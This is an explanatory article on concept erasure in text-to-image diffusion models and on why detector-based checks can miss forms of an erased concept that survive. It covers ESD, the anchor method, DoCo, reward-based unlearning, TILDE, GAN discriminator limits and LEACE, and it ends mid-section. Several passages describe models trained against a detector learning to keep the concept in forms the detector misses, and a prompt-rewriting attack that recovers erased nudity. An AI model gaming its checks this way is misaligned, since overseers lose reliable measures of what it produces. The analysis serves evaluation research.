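# Concept unlearning and its detectors: why a concept a classifier no longer finds can still appear in unseen forms

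## How a concept is erased and how the erasure is checked

Concept unlearning, also called concept erasure, changes a trained AI model so that it stops producing a chosen concept but keeps its other abilities. The concept can be a painter's style, a cartoon character, a class of objects or a type of content such as nudity. A concept is different from its name, so a model could stop responding to "Van Gogh" and still be able to produce his style of painting. Most of this research concerns text-to-image models, which generate pictures from written prompts. Developers train these models on huge amounts of data scraped from the web, including copyrighted art and personal photographs, so requests to remove something usually arrive after the expensive training is done.

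Researchers usually check an erasure by generating pictures from a limited list of prompts and running a detector on them. A detector is any learned function that scores whether a picture shows the concept. The model can pass this test and still generate the concept from other prompts, or in a form the detector misses.

### From prompt to picture

These experiments usually use Stable Diffusion, an open text-to-image model first released in 2022. Its design, introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), has three parts. A text encoder converts the prompt into an embedding, a set of numbers that represents its meaning. A large network called the U-Net starts from random noise, estimates which part of its input is noise, and removes a little of it. It repeats these last two steps, commonly 50 times, until a clean image remains. The U-Net works on a compressed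 version of the image to save computation, so a decoder expands the result into the final picture.

The prompt acts at every one of these steps. It enters the U-Net through layers called cross-attention, and the program also amplifies its effect by a technique called classifier-free guidance. At each step the U-Net estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without, and the program exaggerates the difference:

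$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon(z_t, t) + \alpha\,[\epsilon(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon(z_t, t)]$$

Here $z_t$ is the partly denoised image at step $t$, $c$ is the embedded prompt, $\epsilon$ is the noise estimate and $\alpha$ is a number above 1. The term in brackets is what the prompt contributes. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) amplified this term, decoded it into an image, and found visible features of the style or object in it.

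Newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux replace the U-Net with a transformer, and others use a much larger language model to process the prompt, as *Ultra-High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2025) describes. Erasure research has been slow to adopt these designs. *TILDE* (George, Murata and colleagues, 2026) still calls Stable Diffusion 1.5 the standard base model for this work, so most published results are for a model about four years old.

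### Two ways of erasing

Gandikota and colleagues turned the bracketed difference against the concept. Their method, ESD (for Erased Stable Diffusion), keeps a frozen copy of the original network and trains a second copy. The copy in training draws part of the way towards a picture of, say, "Van Gogh". The frozen network estimates the noise in that half-finished picture with the phrase and without it. The program then subtracts the difference where guidance would have added it, and trains the new network to give the result whenever the phrase comes in:

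$$\epsilon_{\text{new}}(x_t, c, t) \leftarrow \epsilon_{\text{old}}(x_t, t) - \eta\,[\epsilon_{\text{old}}(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\text{old}}(x_t, t)]$$

The factor $\eta$ sets the strength of the erasure and is usually 1. A thousand small updates are enough. The method needs no external images because the model generates its own training images.

The effect of the training depends on which weights it changes. The version called ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters. It removes Van Gogh's style when the prompt names him and leaves other painters' styles nearly unchanged. ESD-u changes the other layers, and it also removes aspects of Van Gogh's style from many other artists' styles. Gandikota and colleagues therefore recommend ESD-x for artists and ESD-u for nudity, which has to be removed even when no prompt mentions it. ESD-x is a sensible choice for preserving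 other artists' styles, but by design it ties the erasure of a painter's style to the painter's name.

In *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023) redirect the concept instead of pushing the model away from it. The user picks a harmless and usually broader anchor concept, such as "cat" for the internet celebrity Grumpy Cat or "painting" for Van Gogh. For Grumpy Cat, they had ChatGPT write 200 prompts about cats, generated 1,000 images from them, and replaced "cat" with "Grumpy Cat" in the prompts. Training then moves the model's noise estimate for the altered prompt towards the estimate for the original one, until both prompts produce an ordinary cat. Training takes about five minutes per concept.

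Both methods use a phrase to represent the concept during training. They use no other description of what a Van Gogh looks like, and how far the change spreads beyond the phrase depends on the network. Gandikota and colleagues wrote that nobody could circumvent their erasure, even with access to the model's weights, whereas Kumari and colleagues conceded that a user with the weights could reintroduce the concept and that a prompt different enough from the phrase might still produce it.

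Both methods date from March 2023 and remain standard points of comparison. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) compares its own method with both, and *FlowErase-RL* (2026), which is about newer generators, includes ESD among its baselines.

### The usual check

The test has hardly changed since. Researchers choose prompts that should produce the concept, generate images from them with the edited model, run a detector on the images and report the share flagged. They also test prompts for other concepts to measure retention, which is how well the model still draws what it was supposed to keep.

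Gandikota and colleagues tested erasure on ten easily recognised classes of object. They made one erased model for each class and generated 500 images per class with the prompt "an image of a [class name]", which a standard image classifier then labelled. On average, the classifier recognised the requested object in 78.2% of images before erasure and 12.6% afterwards. For the nine classes that each model was meant to keep, the average also fell, from 78.2% to 63.2%. Erasure was less effective for some classes, such as churches, where recognition fell only from 73.8% to 54.2%.

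Prompts that follow one sentence pattern cover little of what people type. Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, object that real users write long, detailed prompts and can describe a concept through synonyms. They had a language model list attributes of each concept and combine them into about 10,000 prompts. For artists' styles, their detector found the concept in 63.8% of the original model's images, 9.8% after ESD and 41.3% after the anchor method. It found no sign of the style in more than a third of the original model's images, and the figure doesn't show whether the model left the style out or the detector missed it.

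George and colleagues ran both methods on the same base model and got the opposite order from Moon and colleagues. They used 20 prompts per concept, none of them seen in training, and generated eight images for each. The anchor method scored 0.86 for forgetting styles, against 0.70 for ESD-x and 0.55 for ESD-u (higher is better). The two studies used different styles, training settings, prompts and detectors, and any of these differences could explain the reversal. The share of images flagged depends on the prompts and the detector as well as the model.

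### What serves as a detector

Four kinds of detector recur in this literature. One is the discriminator, a network trained alongside the model while the model learns to fool it. Kumari and colleagues mention an early use of a discriminator to remove data from an older type of image generator.

A fixed classifier is trained in advance on a closed list of labels. The object test above used one, and so does UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark of 50 painting styles whose classifier assigns each image to a style. Such a classifier is quick and repeatable, but one must already exist for the concept being tested.

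Text-image similarity scores avoid that requirement. They use CLIP, a pair of networks that places pictures and phrases in a shared space, where a picture lies close to a phrase that describes it. Kumari and colleagues measured how close each generated picture lay to "Grumpy Cat", and whether it lay closer to that phrase than to the anchor "cat". George and colleagues compare a picture with a descriptor set, a short list of phrases for the concept. Their set for the cartoon creature Pikachu has four phrases, all of which contain the name. They average the four similarities and apply a penalty only when the average exceeds 0.22. Such a score's ability to find a concept depends on the phrases as much as on the picture.

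The most flexible detector is a judge model, a general vision-language model that answers questions about an image. Moon and colleagues use one wherever no specialised classifier exists. They show it three images that the original model made from a prompt, then the erased model's image for the same prompt, and have it reason step by step about whether the concept is present. On a labelled set of artworks, it was right 82.5% of the time. George and colleagues ask a different judge model yes-or-no questions. Their method trains against the CLIP score, so the judge is a held-out detector, meaning it was not used in training.

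People can also judge whether an artist's style has been erased. Gandikota and colleagues showed 13 participants five real works by an artist and asked them to rate, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that another image was by the same artist. Genuine works averaged 3.85, Stable Diffusion's imitations 3.21, and images from the ESD-x models 1.12. These ratings are strong evidence about the images shown, but every prompt used to generate images contained the artist's name. More perceptive judges would not remove this limitation, because they still could not assess images that were never generated.

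### Two ways to miss what remains

A residual is an appearance or internal trace of the concept that survives the erasure and that the prompts or detector in use did not cover. It can be missed because of the prompt, the image, or both. Researchers call data out-of-distribution when it is unlike the training data, but the term is ambiguous here unless one says whether it describes the prompt or the image.

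| | The detector recognises this kind of image | The detector does not recognise this kind of image |
|---|---|---|
| **The check included this prompt** | "A painting by Van Gogh" gives a picture with his familiar swirls. The detector flags it, and the erasure fails the test. | The same prompt gives a picture in his style that the detector passes. The test counts it as a success. |
| **The check did not include this prompt** | "Starry Night" gives a picture that the detector would flag, but nobody generated it. | A description without names ("thick curling strokes, a village under a turning sky") gives a picture in his style that the detector would pass anyway. |

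After Kumari and colleagues trained a model to produce ordinary paintings in response to prompts for Van Gogh, the prompt "starry night painting" still produced his *Starry Night*. They then successfully erased that title too. But this remedy applies "upon discovery", so somebody has to think of the title first. Testing more prompts, rather than using a better detector, helps with this kind of residual.

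When the detector misses a concept in an image, a better detector would help but more prompts would not. Gandikota and colleagues noticed that ESD sometimes removes a concept's most distinctive parts and leaves the rest, so that churches lose their crosses and parachutes their ribs. A classifier that relies on crosses would miss such a church. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (Cho, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) warns that a model may also alter a style's visible features just enough that the classifier no longer detects it, while keeping the style itself. If a prompt describes Van Gogh's style without naming him and produces an unfamiliar-looking version of it, the researcher needs both a longer list of prompts and a better detector to find it.

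### The model that never saw the concept

Even when the detector is right that a picture contains no Van Gogh, it may be unclear why the style is missing. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) points out that a diffusion model produces a coherent picture even from a random string of letters. An erased model that draws something else for the prompt "image of a dog" may have lost the concept of dogs, or may only steer away from it when the word is in the prompt.

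The natural standard of comparison for an erased model is a model trained from scratch on the same data minus everything that shows the concept. A perfectly erased model would be indistinguishable from this reference, including in how it responds to the words "Van Gogh". Cho and colleagues built approximations of the reference for three painters. Given Van Gogh's name, their reference models produced images in a consistent but wrong style, with a lot of brown and blue and wavy backgrounds, and the same style appeared after training with other random seeds. ESD's images for the same prompts had no particular style.

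The UnlearnCanvas classifier barely detected this difference. It found no Van Gogh in 99% of the reference model's images and in 100% of ESD's. Cho and colleagues therefore also measured how improbable each model's images are under the other model, a distance that is zero when the two behave identically. Two reference models with different seeds were 1.92 apart. ESD was 209.4 from its reference, and the model before any erasure was 108.2 away, so by this measure the erasure moved the model further from the reference. This distance does not show that the model can still produce Van Gogh's style, since it can also reflect differences unrelated to him. The references are also imperfect, because Cho and colleagues started from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and held the three painters out of only a further round of training. The blue and wavy backgrounds may therefore partly come from what the base model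 had already seen.

The main reason for such shortcuts is the amount of compute that training requires. In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) put the training of Stable Diffusion 1.4 at 150,000 hours on A100 graphics processors, and a proper reference would need a new training run for every concept. They did train a smaller model from scratch, on about nine million photographs and no art, which took 11,432 hours.

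Retraining a model without a concept also requires finding the data to leave out, and at this scale the search needs a detector. Ren and colleagues filtered their photographs by keywords in the captions and then by CLIP similarity to terms for art. Manual inspection still found artwork in about 70 of every 10,000 images, down from 315. In a larger example, Stable Diffusion 2.0's developers retrained it on data filtered to remove explicit images. Gandikota and colleagues used a detector to count pictures with exposed body parts over 4,703 test prompts. They counted 417 from the retrained model, 796 from version 1.4, and 134 from version 1.4 after it was edited with ESD. That cheap edit did better on the detector than retraining, which is supposedly the ideal.

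Ren and colleagues briefly trained their art-free model further on 9 to 50 paintings by a single artist. It learned the style well enough that 76.2% of participants preferred its version to what Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew from the artist's name. So if a tester trains an erased model on two dozen Van Goghs and it then produces an image in his style, that doesn't by itself show that any of the style survived the erasure.

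## Training a generator against a detector

Neither ESD nor the anchor method uses a detector during training, so what they erase depends heavily on the prompt's wording. Other methods include a detector in training, so the pictures the model generates also determine how its weights change. In principle, such a method could suppress Van Gogh's style wherever it appears. But the detector then defines the concept, so any picture in his style that it misses counts as harmless.

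### A discriminator between two prompts

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning Concepts in Diffusion Model via Concept Domain Correction*, wanted erasure to work beyond the training prompts. They argue that the anchor method's result depends too much on how its paired prompts are worded. Their method, DoCo, tries to match the whole range of pictures the model produces for the concept being erased to the range it produces for the anchor concept. It uses a discriminator to find differences between the two.

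Training starts with generated images, to which the program adds noise. The U-Net then removes a little of the noise, either with the anchor prompt or with the target prompt. The discriminator receives the slightly cleaner results and estimates the probability that each one came from the anchor prompt. The two networks pull the same quantity in opposite directions:

$$\min_{\epsilon_\theta}\max_{D}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p(x|c)}\big[\log D(x_{t-1}(c))\big]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p(x|c^*)}\big[\log\big(1-D(x_{t-1}(c^*))\big)\big]$$

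Here $c^*$ is the target concept, $c$ is the anchor, $x_{t-1}(\cdot)$ is the partly denoised image under each prompt, and $D$ is the discriminator's estimate. The discriminator raises the total by scoring anchor results near 1 and target results near 0. The U-Net, $\epsilon_\theta$, lowers it by making its results for "Grumpy Cat" resemble those for "cat". At the ideal end point, the discriminator does no better than chance, but this shows only that this particular network cannot distinguish the two sets of results.

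In the formula, the second group of images comes from the target prompt, but the accompanying description mentions only images made from the anchor prompt. If all the images do come from the anchor prompt, the discriminator receives only what the name changes in one denoising step of an ordinary cat, never a finished image of Grumpy Cat.

The discriminator is a small network with five convolutional layers. It follows a standard design called PatchGAN, which scores patches of its input separately. Training runs for 2,000 iterations with batches of eight. The first 1,000 update only the discriminator, so it is already partly trained when the U-Net begins to change.

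DoCo also protects other concepts. At each iteration the program computes the update that would best erase the target, $G_u$, and the update that would best preserve the anchor, $G_r$. If the angle between them is more than 90 degrees, the erasure would damage what the model should keep, and the program subtracts the conflicting part:

$$G = G_u - \frac{G_u\cdot G_r}{\lVert G_r\rVert^2}\,G_r$$

Wu and colleagues tested the result by generating ten images from each of 80 sentence templates and scoring them with CLIP. CLIP recognised Snoopy in 93.0% of the images made from his name before erasure and in 35.8% afterwards. Recognition of Mickey Mouse, which the model was supposed to keep, fell only from 93.3% to 89.2%. Without the protection, Snoopy fell slightly further, to 31.5%, but Mickey fell to 77.3%. An ordinary penalty for damaging other concepts kept Mickey at 92.0% but left Snoopy at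 60.3%, so subtracting the conflict erased Snoopy much more effectively than adding a penalty.

After DoCo erased Van Gogh's style, CLIP recognised it in 31.1% of images, while it still recognised Picasso's in 100% and Rembrandt's in 98.1%. For named painters, DoCo's advantage over ESD was mostly in preserving other artists' styles. When the target was Picasso, both methods reduced recognition of his style to about 32%, but Van Gogh's remained recognisable in 97.8% of images after DoCo and 74.4% after ESD.

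Wu and colleagues' more ambitious claim is that unlearning extends to prompts that never name the concept, which they call out-of-distribution prompts. Their main paper supports this with example images. A model that has unlearned "Van Gogh" no longer draws his painting for "Starry Night", and a model that has unlearned "dog" no longer draws a husky, while models trained with competing methods still do. These examples show that unlearning can affect prompts outside the training set, but not how often it does. The paper's tables don't measure this either, because all their prompt templates contain the concept's name.

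Wu and colleagues reject filters that check finished images because a filter depends on its detector and shares the detector's biases. Their discriminator is also a detector, but unlike a fixed filter, it keeps training as the model changes, so it can learn to recognise new differences between the two prompts. It still learns only from the images it receives, and none of those are generated from the prompt "Starry Night".

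### A classifier's score as a reward

A method can also use an existing detector. *Critic-Guided Reinforcement Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (Vysotskyi, Kohut and colleagues, 2026) does this with reinforcement learning. The model generates a picture, a classifier scores it, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the steps that led to high-scoring pictures. The update needs only the score, so the method could work even with a detector whose internal calculations are inaccessible.

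For objects, the detector is a CLIP-based classifier trained on 20 classes, including cats, towers and sandwiches. If the model is unlearning cats and the classifier gives a picture an 80% probability of showing one, the reward is 2 out of 10. The lower the probability, the higher the reward.

The difficulty is that the reward arrives only after 50 denoising steps, and it doesn't show which of them mattered. Vysotskyi and colleagues therefore train a second network, the critic, to predict the final reward from a half-finished picture. The update compares the actual reward with that prediction:

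$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\,\big(r(x_0,c)-V(x_t,c,t)\big)\Big]$$

The first factor is the direction that makes a particular denoising step more likely. The second is the reward $r$ for the finished picture minus the critic's prediction $V$, made before that step. The update makes the step more likely if the picture is better than predicted and less likely if it is worse. Subtracting the prediction doesn't change the average update, because the prediction doesn't depend on which step the model takes, but it makes individual updates vary less.

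The critic's task is difficult because pictures from early in denoising are mostly noise. In a test on pictures from all stages of denoising, the critic identified the right class in 43.3% of cases, compared with 29.8% for a version that wasn't given the stage. The critic starts from the same CLIP model as the reward classifier, so it is not an independent check on that classifier.

Each class had 80 training prompts, such as "Rabbit with a mischievous twinkle in its eye". Training used only prompts for the concept being erased and had no separate term for preserving other concepts. It took two to five hours per class on one graphics processor.

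Vysotskyi and colleagues then tested each model on UnlearnCanvas, with 20 images for every combination of 20 objects and 51 styles. The benchmark's own classifier scored the images, serving as a held-out detector. It failed to find the erased object in 95.4% of the images that should have shown it, and it recognised the other objects in 81.6% of theirs. The corresponding figures, taken from an earlier comparison rather than new runs, were 92.2% and 55.8% for ESD, and 46.7% and 90.1% for the anchor method. Retention varied widely with the object erased. The classifier recognised other objects in 96.4% of images after the model unlearned rabbits, but in only 64.8% after it unlearned fishes.

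They also applied the method to nudity, using one public detector as the reward and another, NudeNet, to check the results. NudeNet counted 40 exposed body parts across a standard set of test prompts, against 743 for the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 123 for ESD. The reduction is therefore not just an artifact of the detector used in training. We can't tell from the total whether the training detector would also flag the pictures behind the remaining 40 cases or pass them.

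Vysotskyi and colleagues acknowledge that a poor detector could lead the model to produce images that still contain the concept but evade detection, and that the detector's coverage limits their results. The reward creates this risk because it is the same whether a cat is absent or present but undetected.

### A target written down in advance

DoCo and the reward method both specify how to change the model. George and colleagues argue that one should first specify which pictures the changed model ought to draw, and how often. Their method, TILDE, looks for the smallest change to the original model's output that keeps the concept below a chosen level. "Smallest" here refers to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. The solution has a simple form:

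$$p_{\text{target}}(x\mid y)=\frac{p_{\text{pre}}(x\mid y)\,e^{-E(x)}}{Z(y)}$$

For a prompt $y$, the original model generates picture $x$ with probability $p_{\text{pre}}(x\mid y)$. The energy $E(x)$ is a penalty for showing the concept. Multiplying this probability by $e^{-E(x)}$ makes penalised pictures rarer, and dividing by $Z(y)$ brings the total probability back to 1. Two pictures with no penalty keep their original ratio, so one that was four times as common as the other still is.

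The penalty depends on $s(x)$, the picture's average CLIP similarity to the concept's descriptor set, and applies only above a threshold $\tau$:

$$E(x)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } s(x)\le\tau\\ \lambda\,\big(e^{\alpha(s(x)-\tau)}-1\big) & \text{if } s(x)>\tau\end{cases}$$

For characters, the threshold is 0.22 and the steepness $\alpha$ is 10. At the largest strength George and colleagues tried, $\lambda = 5$, a picture with a similarity of 0.30 keeps about 0.2% of its original weight, one at 0.23 keeps about 59%, and one at 0.22 keeps all of it. Pictures just above the threshold therefore become only somewhat less likely.

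To make the model draw pictures in these proportions, George and colleagues borrow from GFlowNets, a family of methods for drawing samples in proportion to a given weight. Training compares each denoising step of the new model with the same step of the original:

$$\frac{P_\theta(z_{t-1}\mid z_t,y)}{P_{\text{pre}}(z_{t-1}\mid z_t,y)}=\frac{F(z_{t-1},y)}{F(z_t,y)}$$

The quantity $F$ is large when a half-finished picture $z$ is likely to end up unpenalised, and small when it is likely to end up showing the concept. Training makes steps that increase $F$ more likely. When the ratios for all the steps are multiplied together, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving only the penalty on the finished picture.

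The value of $F$ is unknown, so the program trains a network to estimate how its logarithm changes with the picture. At each stage, the program predicts the finished picture from the current one and scores the prediction with CLIP. If the score is below the threshold, the penalty has no effect and the training objective favours the step the original model would have taken, whether the picture shows an ordinary mouse or a Pikachu that CLIP doesn't recognise.

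The threshold is essential for retaining other concepts. When George and colleagues removed it while erasing Pikachu, every picture received some penalty, and the judge model detected no Pikachu in the test images. But compared with a threshold of 0.22, recognition fell from 0.76 to 0.08 for related characters and from 0.88 to 0.49 for unrelated concepts. When they raised the threshold well above 0.22, Pikachu began to return. They recommend setting it so that 90 to 95% of ordinary harmless pictures fall below it. This method doesn't account for how many forms of the concept also fall below the threshold.

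Another version kept the penalty but trained the model simply to maximise its score, using an established algorithm that the reward method also builds on. Forgetting remained at 0.98, but recognition of unrelated concepts fell to 0.33. Sampling pictures in proportion to a weight avoided that collapse, because the model was not rewarded for concentrating on a few safe pictures.

The comparison with other methods covers four objects, four characters and three styles. In the table, "forgotten" is the share of images in which the judge model did not detect the erased concept, and "related kept" is the judge model's accuracy on neighbouring concepts. MACE is an earlier method for erasing many concepts at once, and DUO trains on preferences between images with and without the concept.

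| Method | Objects forgotten | Related kept | Characters forgotten | Related kept | Styles forgotten | Related kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Anchor method | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| MACE | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| DUO | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| TILDE | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.76 |

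TILDE has the best overall balance in this table, although the anchor method and DUO keep more of the concepts related to objects. MACE got a perfect score for styles because its model could barely draw anything recognisable, with an accuracy of 0.01 on unrelated concepts.

George and colleagues also used Cho and colleagues' measure to find the distance from models trained without the erased style. Averaged over three painters, the distance was 130 for TILDE, 152 for the anchor method and 200 for ESD-x. TILDE's distance was the smallest in the comparison but may still be far from ideal, since Cho and colleagues' two reference models were only 1.92 apart. Some distance would remain even if the training worked perfectly, because TILDE's target only changes how often the original model's pictures appear. A model never trained on Van Gogh may produce pictures for his name that the original would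 hardly ever produce.

### How removal can enlarge the undetected share

George and colleagues say that under their formula, harmless pictures "share the freed mass proportionally". So do all other pictures without a penalty, including pictures of the concept that the detector misses. A constructed example shows how much this can matter. It assumes that the original model responds to one prompt as in the first column of figures below, and that the penalty is strong enough to remove everything the detector finds.

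| Constructed example | Before erasure | After ideal erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Concept, detected | 90% | 0% |
| Concept, undetected | 2% | 20% |
| Harmless | 8% | 80% |

Only the 2% and the 8% remain. Together they made up 10% of the original probability, so dividing by that total makes each ten times as common. The model now draws the concept in 20% of pictures, all in forms that the detector used in training misses. This is still a large reduction from the original 92%.

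If $u$ is the share of pictures that show the concept undetected before erasure and $h$ is the harmless share, the undetected share afterwards is $u/(u+h)$, so it depends on what else the model draws for the prompt. If a vaguer prompt gave 8% detected, 2% undetected and 90% harmless pictures, the undetected share would rise only from 2% to about 2.2%. The increase is greatest for prompts that almost always produce the concept, which erasure tests normally use.

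The reward method has no such target, but its updates have a similar flaw. In the same example, suppose that detected pictures get a reward of 0 and all others get 10. The average reward at the start is 1, so a good critic would predict about 1. An undetected picture of the concept and a harmless picture would then both score about 9 points above the prediction, and training would make the steps that led to either one more likely.

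DoCo instead aims to replace the target concept's pictures with the anchor's, so in the ideal case undetected forms would not gain a larger share of the output. They could survive only where the discriminator fails to detect them.

### What happens to undetected forms in practice

The example describes the result TILDE aims for, which a real model may not reach. A network doesn't store each picture separately, so the weights that draw a typical Pikachu probably also help draw an unusual one, and an update that suppresses the typical form may suppress both. George and colleagues note that pictures below the threshold can still change indirectly, because they share weights with penalised pictures and because training carries the penalty back through the denoising steps. They also say that their training objective doesn't guarantee the target distribution.

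Damage to neighbouring concepts is good evidence for this reply. TILDE's main version trains only on prompts for the erased concept. After this version erased Pikachu, the judge's accuracy on related characters was 0.76, compared with 0.89 for the unedited model across the tests. When George and colleagues added prompts for related concepts to the training, accuracy rose to 0.84. If the update changes pictures of other characters that were never in the training, it probably changes unfamiliar pictures of Pikachu too. The size of this effect is less certain, because training also favours the original model's behaviour wherever the score is below the threshold.

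The judge model provides more direct evidence because it was not used in training. After Pikachu was erased, the judge detected him in fewer than 1% of the test images. This rules out a 20% residue on those prompts, unless the judge missed the same forms as CLIP. Styles were harder to remove. The judge still detected Van Gogh's style in 5% of images, Monet's in 13% and cartoon style in 18%. Some of these images may contain forms that survived training because CLIP misses them, and others may be ordinary failures that CLIP would flag.

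To separate them, researchers could score the same images with both detectors, before and after erasure, and count those that the judge flags but CLIP does not. An increase would be a direct sign of the effect in the example. George and colleagues report the judge's totals but not this count, and Vysotskyi and colleagues report only totals for their held-out detectors. For concepts that CLIP measures poorly, George and colleagues suggest using a stronger detector or a group of detectors, which should leave fewer forms unpenalised.

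The prompts limit this evidence too. TILDE's test prompts are new sentences, but they name the concept, as its training prompts do. "Van Gogh starry night" is even among the training prompts, so a test with similar wording would be less novel than it looks. Vysotskyi and colleagues tested nudity removal more severely, with an attack that rewrites prompts to recover the erased content. Against the reward method, the attack succeeded on 9.7% of prompts, up from 0% for the unaltered prompts. Against ESD, it raised the success rate from 20.4% to 76.1%, although two other methods resisted it better than the reward method did. Training against a detector had suppressed much more than the training prompts covered, but the attack still recovered some of what remained.

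## What a defeated classifier proves

Traces of Grumpy Cat can remain in the results even when DoCo's discriminator does no better than chance. Chance performance would rule them out if the discriminator were the best one possible, but no real discriminator is.

Much of the relevant theory, and the earliest experiments, come from representation erasure. Researchers try to remove one kind of information, such as the gender of a text's author, from a network's representations, which are the lists of numbers it converts its input into. They face the same question of whether examples with the concept and examples without it are really alike if a classifier cannot tell them apart.

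### The best possible discriminator

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the contest between generator and discriminator that DoCo adapts. They worked out what the best possible discriminator would do with two sources that supply equal numbers of pictures. If $p(x)$ is the probability that the first source produces picture $x$, and $q(x)$ is the probability that the second does, the best estimate of the chance that $x$ came from the first is

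$$D^*(x)=\frac{p(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

A picture three times as common in the first source as in the second scores 3/4. If every picture scores 1/2, then $p(x)=q(x)$ for every picture, and the two sources are identical.

If a model were as likely to produce any given picture from the prompt "Grumpy Cat" as from "cat", that would be a strong erasure result, because it would apply even to odd versions of Grumpy Cat that no existing detector recognises. But if "cat" occasionally produced Grumpy Cat, "Grumpy Cat" would do so just as often, and the result would not cover any other prompt.

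The proof assumes that the discriminator can be any function and that it reaches its optimum before each generator update. Goodfellow and colleagues say that optimising the discriminator fully would take too much computation and would make it overfit a finite set of examples. Their algorithm therefore alternates between updating the two networks, and in their experiments the discriminator got one update for each generator update.

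### What a limited discriminator can measure

A real discriminator has a fixed design and a finite number of adjustable weights, so it can only represent a limited class of functions. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, define a distance that depends on that class, $\mathcal{F}$:

$$d_{\mathcal{F}}(\mu,\nu)=\sup_{D\in\mathcal{F}}\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}[D(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\nu}[D(x)]\,\Big|$$

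Here $\mu$ and $\nu$ are the two distributions of pictures, and $D$ gives each picture a score between 0 and 1. The distance is the largest gap between the average scores on the two distributions that any function in the class produces.

If the class is rich enough, a distance of zero means that the distributions are equal. But if it contains only networks of a certain size, the distance can be zero or close to it even for very different distributions, and shows only that each network's average output is similar on both.

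Arora and colleagues calculated how few pictures a generator needs to pass such a test. For discriminators with $p$ parameters and a tolerance of $\varepsilon$, it needs roughly $p/\varepsilon^2$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. A random sample of that size is almost certain to be within $\varepsilon$ of the whole distribution, however varied the distribution is, so a generator that only repeated those pictures would pass. Giving the discriminator more examples of the full distribution doesn't help, because its number of parameters sets the limit.

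With a million parameters and a tolerance of 0.1, the number is still on the order of 100 million pictures, so the theorem doesn't show that a handful would be enough. But the generator can succeed without learning the target distribution. A generator with roughly $p^2$ parameters (again ignoring some factors) can keep every discriminator of size $p$ close to chance, if it can produce any given picture.

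For erasure, the main worry is a small amount of the concept mixed in with harmless pictures. Suppose a share $u$ of an erased model's pictures still show the concept and the rest match the harmless distribution exactly. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, a discriminator's average score on the model's pictures can differ from its average on harmless pictures by at most $u$. If 1% of the pictures still show the concept, the difference is at most 0.01, which ordinary fluctuations in training could easily hide. If the discriminator gives those pictures the same average score as harmless ones, the difference is zero however large $u$ is.

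A richer class would miss less, but a sufficiently flexible discriminator can find differences between two sets of pictures even if they come from the same source. For example, Arora and colleagues compared a high-dimensional bell curve with a sample drawn from it. The Wasserstein distance between them, which uses a very rich class of functions, is at least 1.1 unless the sample is impractically large.

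*On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (2017) describes this conflict in general terms. According to the paper, two distributions at distance zero are equal if weighted sums of the discriminators can approximate every bounded continuous function. But its guarantee that results on samples carry over to the full distributions requires a small enough set of discriminators.

The averages also cover only the inputs the discriminator receives. *Deep Concept Removal* (Klochkov, Ton and colleagues, 2023) raises this objection to adversarial methods in general, since a representation may be independent of the concept on the training distribution but not on other data.

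Removing a concept can sometimes extend to unfamiliar inputs. Klochkov and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits with striped backgrounds, where the angle of the stripes indicated the digit, and tested them on digits without stripes. Their method uses a separate set of examples, some with stripes and some without, to penalise a network for encoding stripes. When those examples were letters instead of digits, accuracy on the plain digits was only about 3% lower. But stripes are a simple pattern, and the researchers knew exactly what they looked like.

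### A concept that linear classifiers miss

A constructed example shows how a concept can be fully present yet undetectable by a whole class of classifiers. Two painters, Anna and Ben, each paint cool and warm scenes. Anna uses thick strokes for cool scenes and thin strokes for warm ones, and Ben does the opposite. All four combinations of scene and stroke are equally common.

| Colour $a$ | Stroke $b$ | Product $ab$ | Painter |
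|---|---|---|---|
| +1 (cool) | +1 (thick) | +1 | Anna |
| −1 (warm) | −1 (thin) | +1 | Anna |
| +1 (cool) | −1 (thin) | −1 | Ben |
| −1 (warm) | +1 (thick) | −1 | Ben |

A linear classifier calculates a weighted sum, $w_1a+w_2b+k$. Colour and stroke both average 0 across Anna's pictures and across Ben's, so the average score is $k$ for both painters, whatever the weights. Ordinary training sets both weights to zero, which gives every picture the same score. Multiplying the two signs, however, identifies the painter every time. A network with two hidden units can also tell the painters apart by computing $\max(0,a+b)+\max(0,-a-b)$, which is 2 for Anna and 0 for Ben.

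A linear classifier can beat chance here. A rule that answers "Anna" only when $a+b$ is greater than 1 gets three of the four rows right. The argument about averages applies to convex losses, the bowl-shaped measures of error that developers use to train most classifiers, but not to the number of correct answers after someone picks a cut-off.

### What LEACE guarantees

*LEACE* (2023) bases an erasure method on the argument about averages. It calls a concept linearly guarded when, for any convex loss, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. It proves that this happens exactly when examples with the concept and examples without it have the same average representation.

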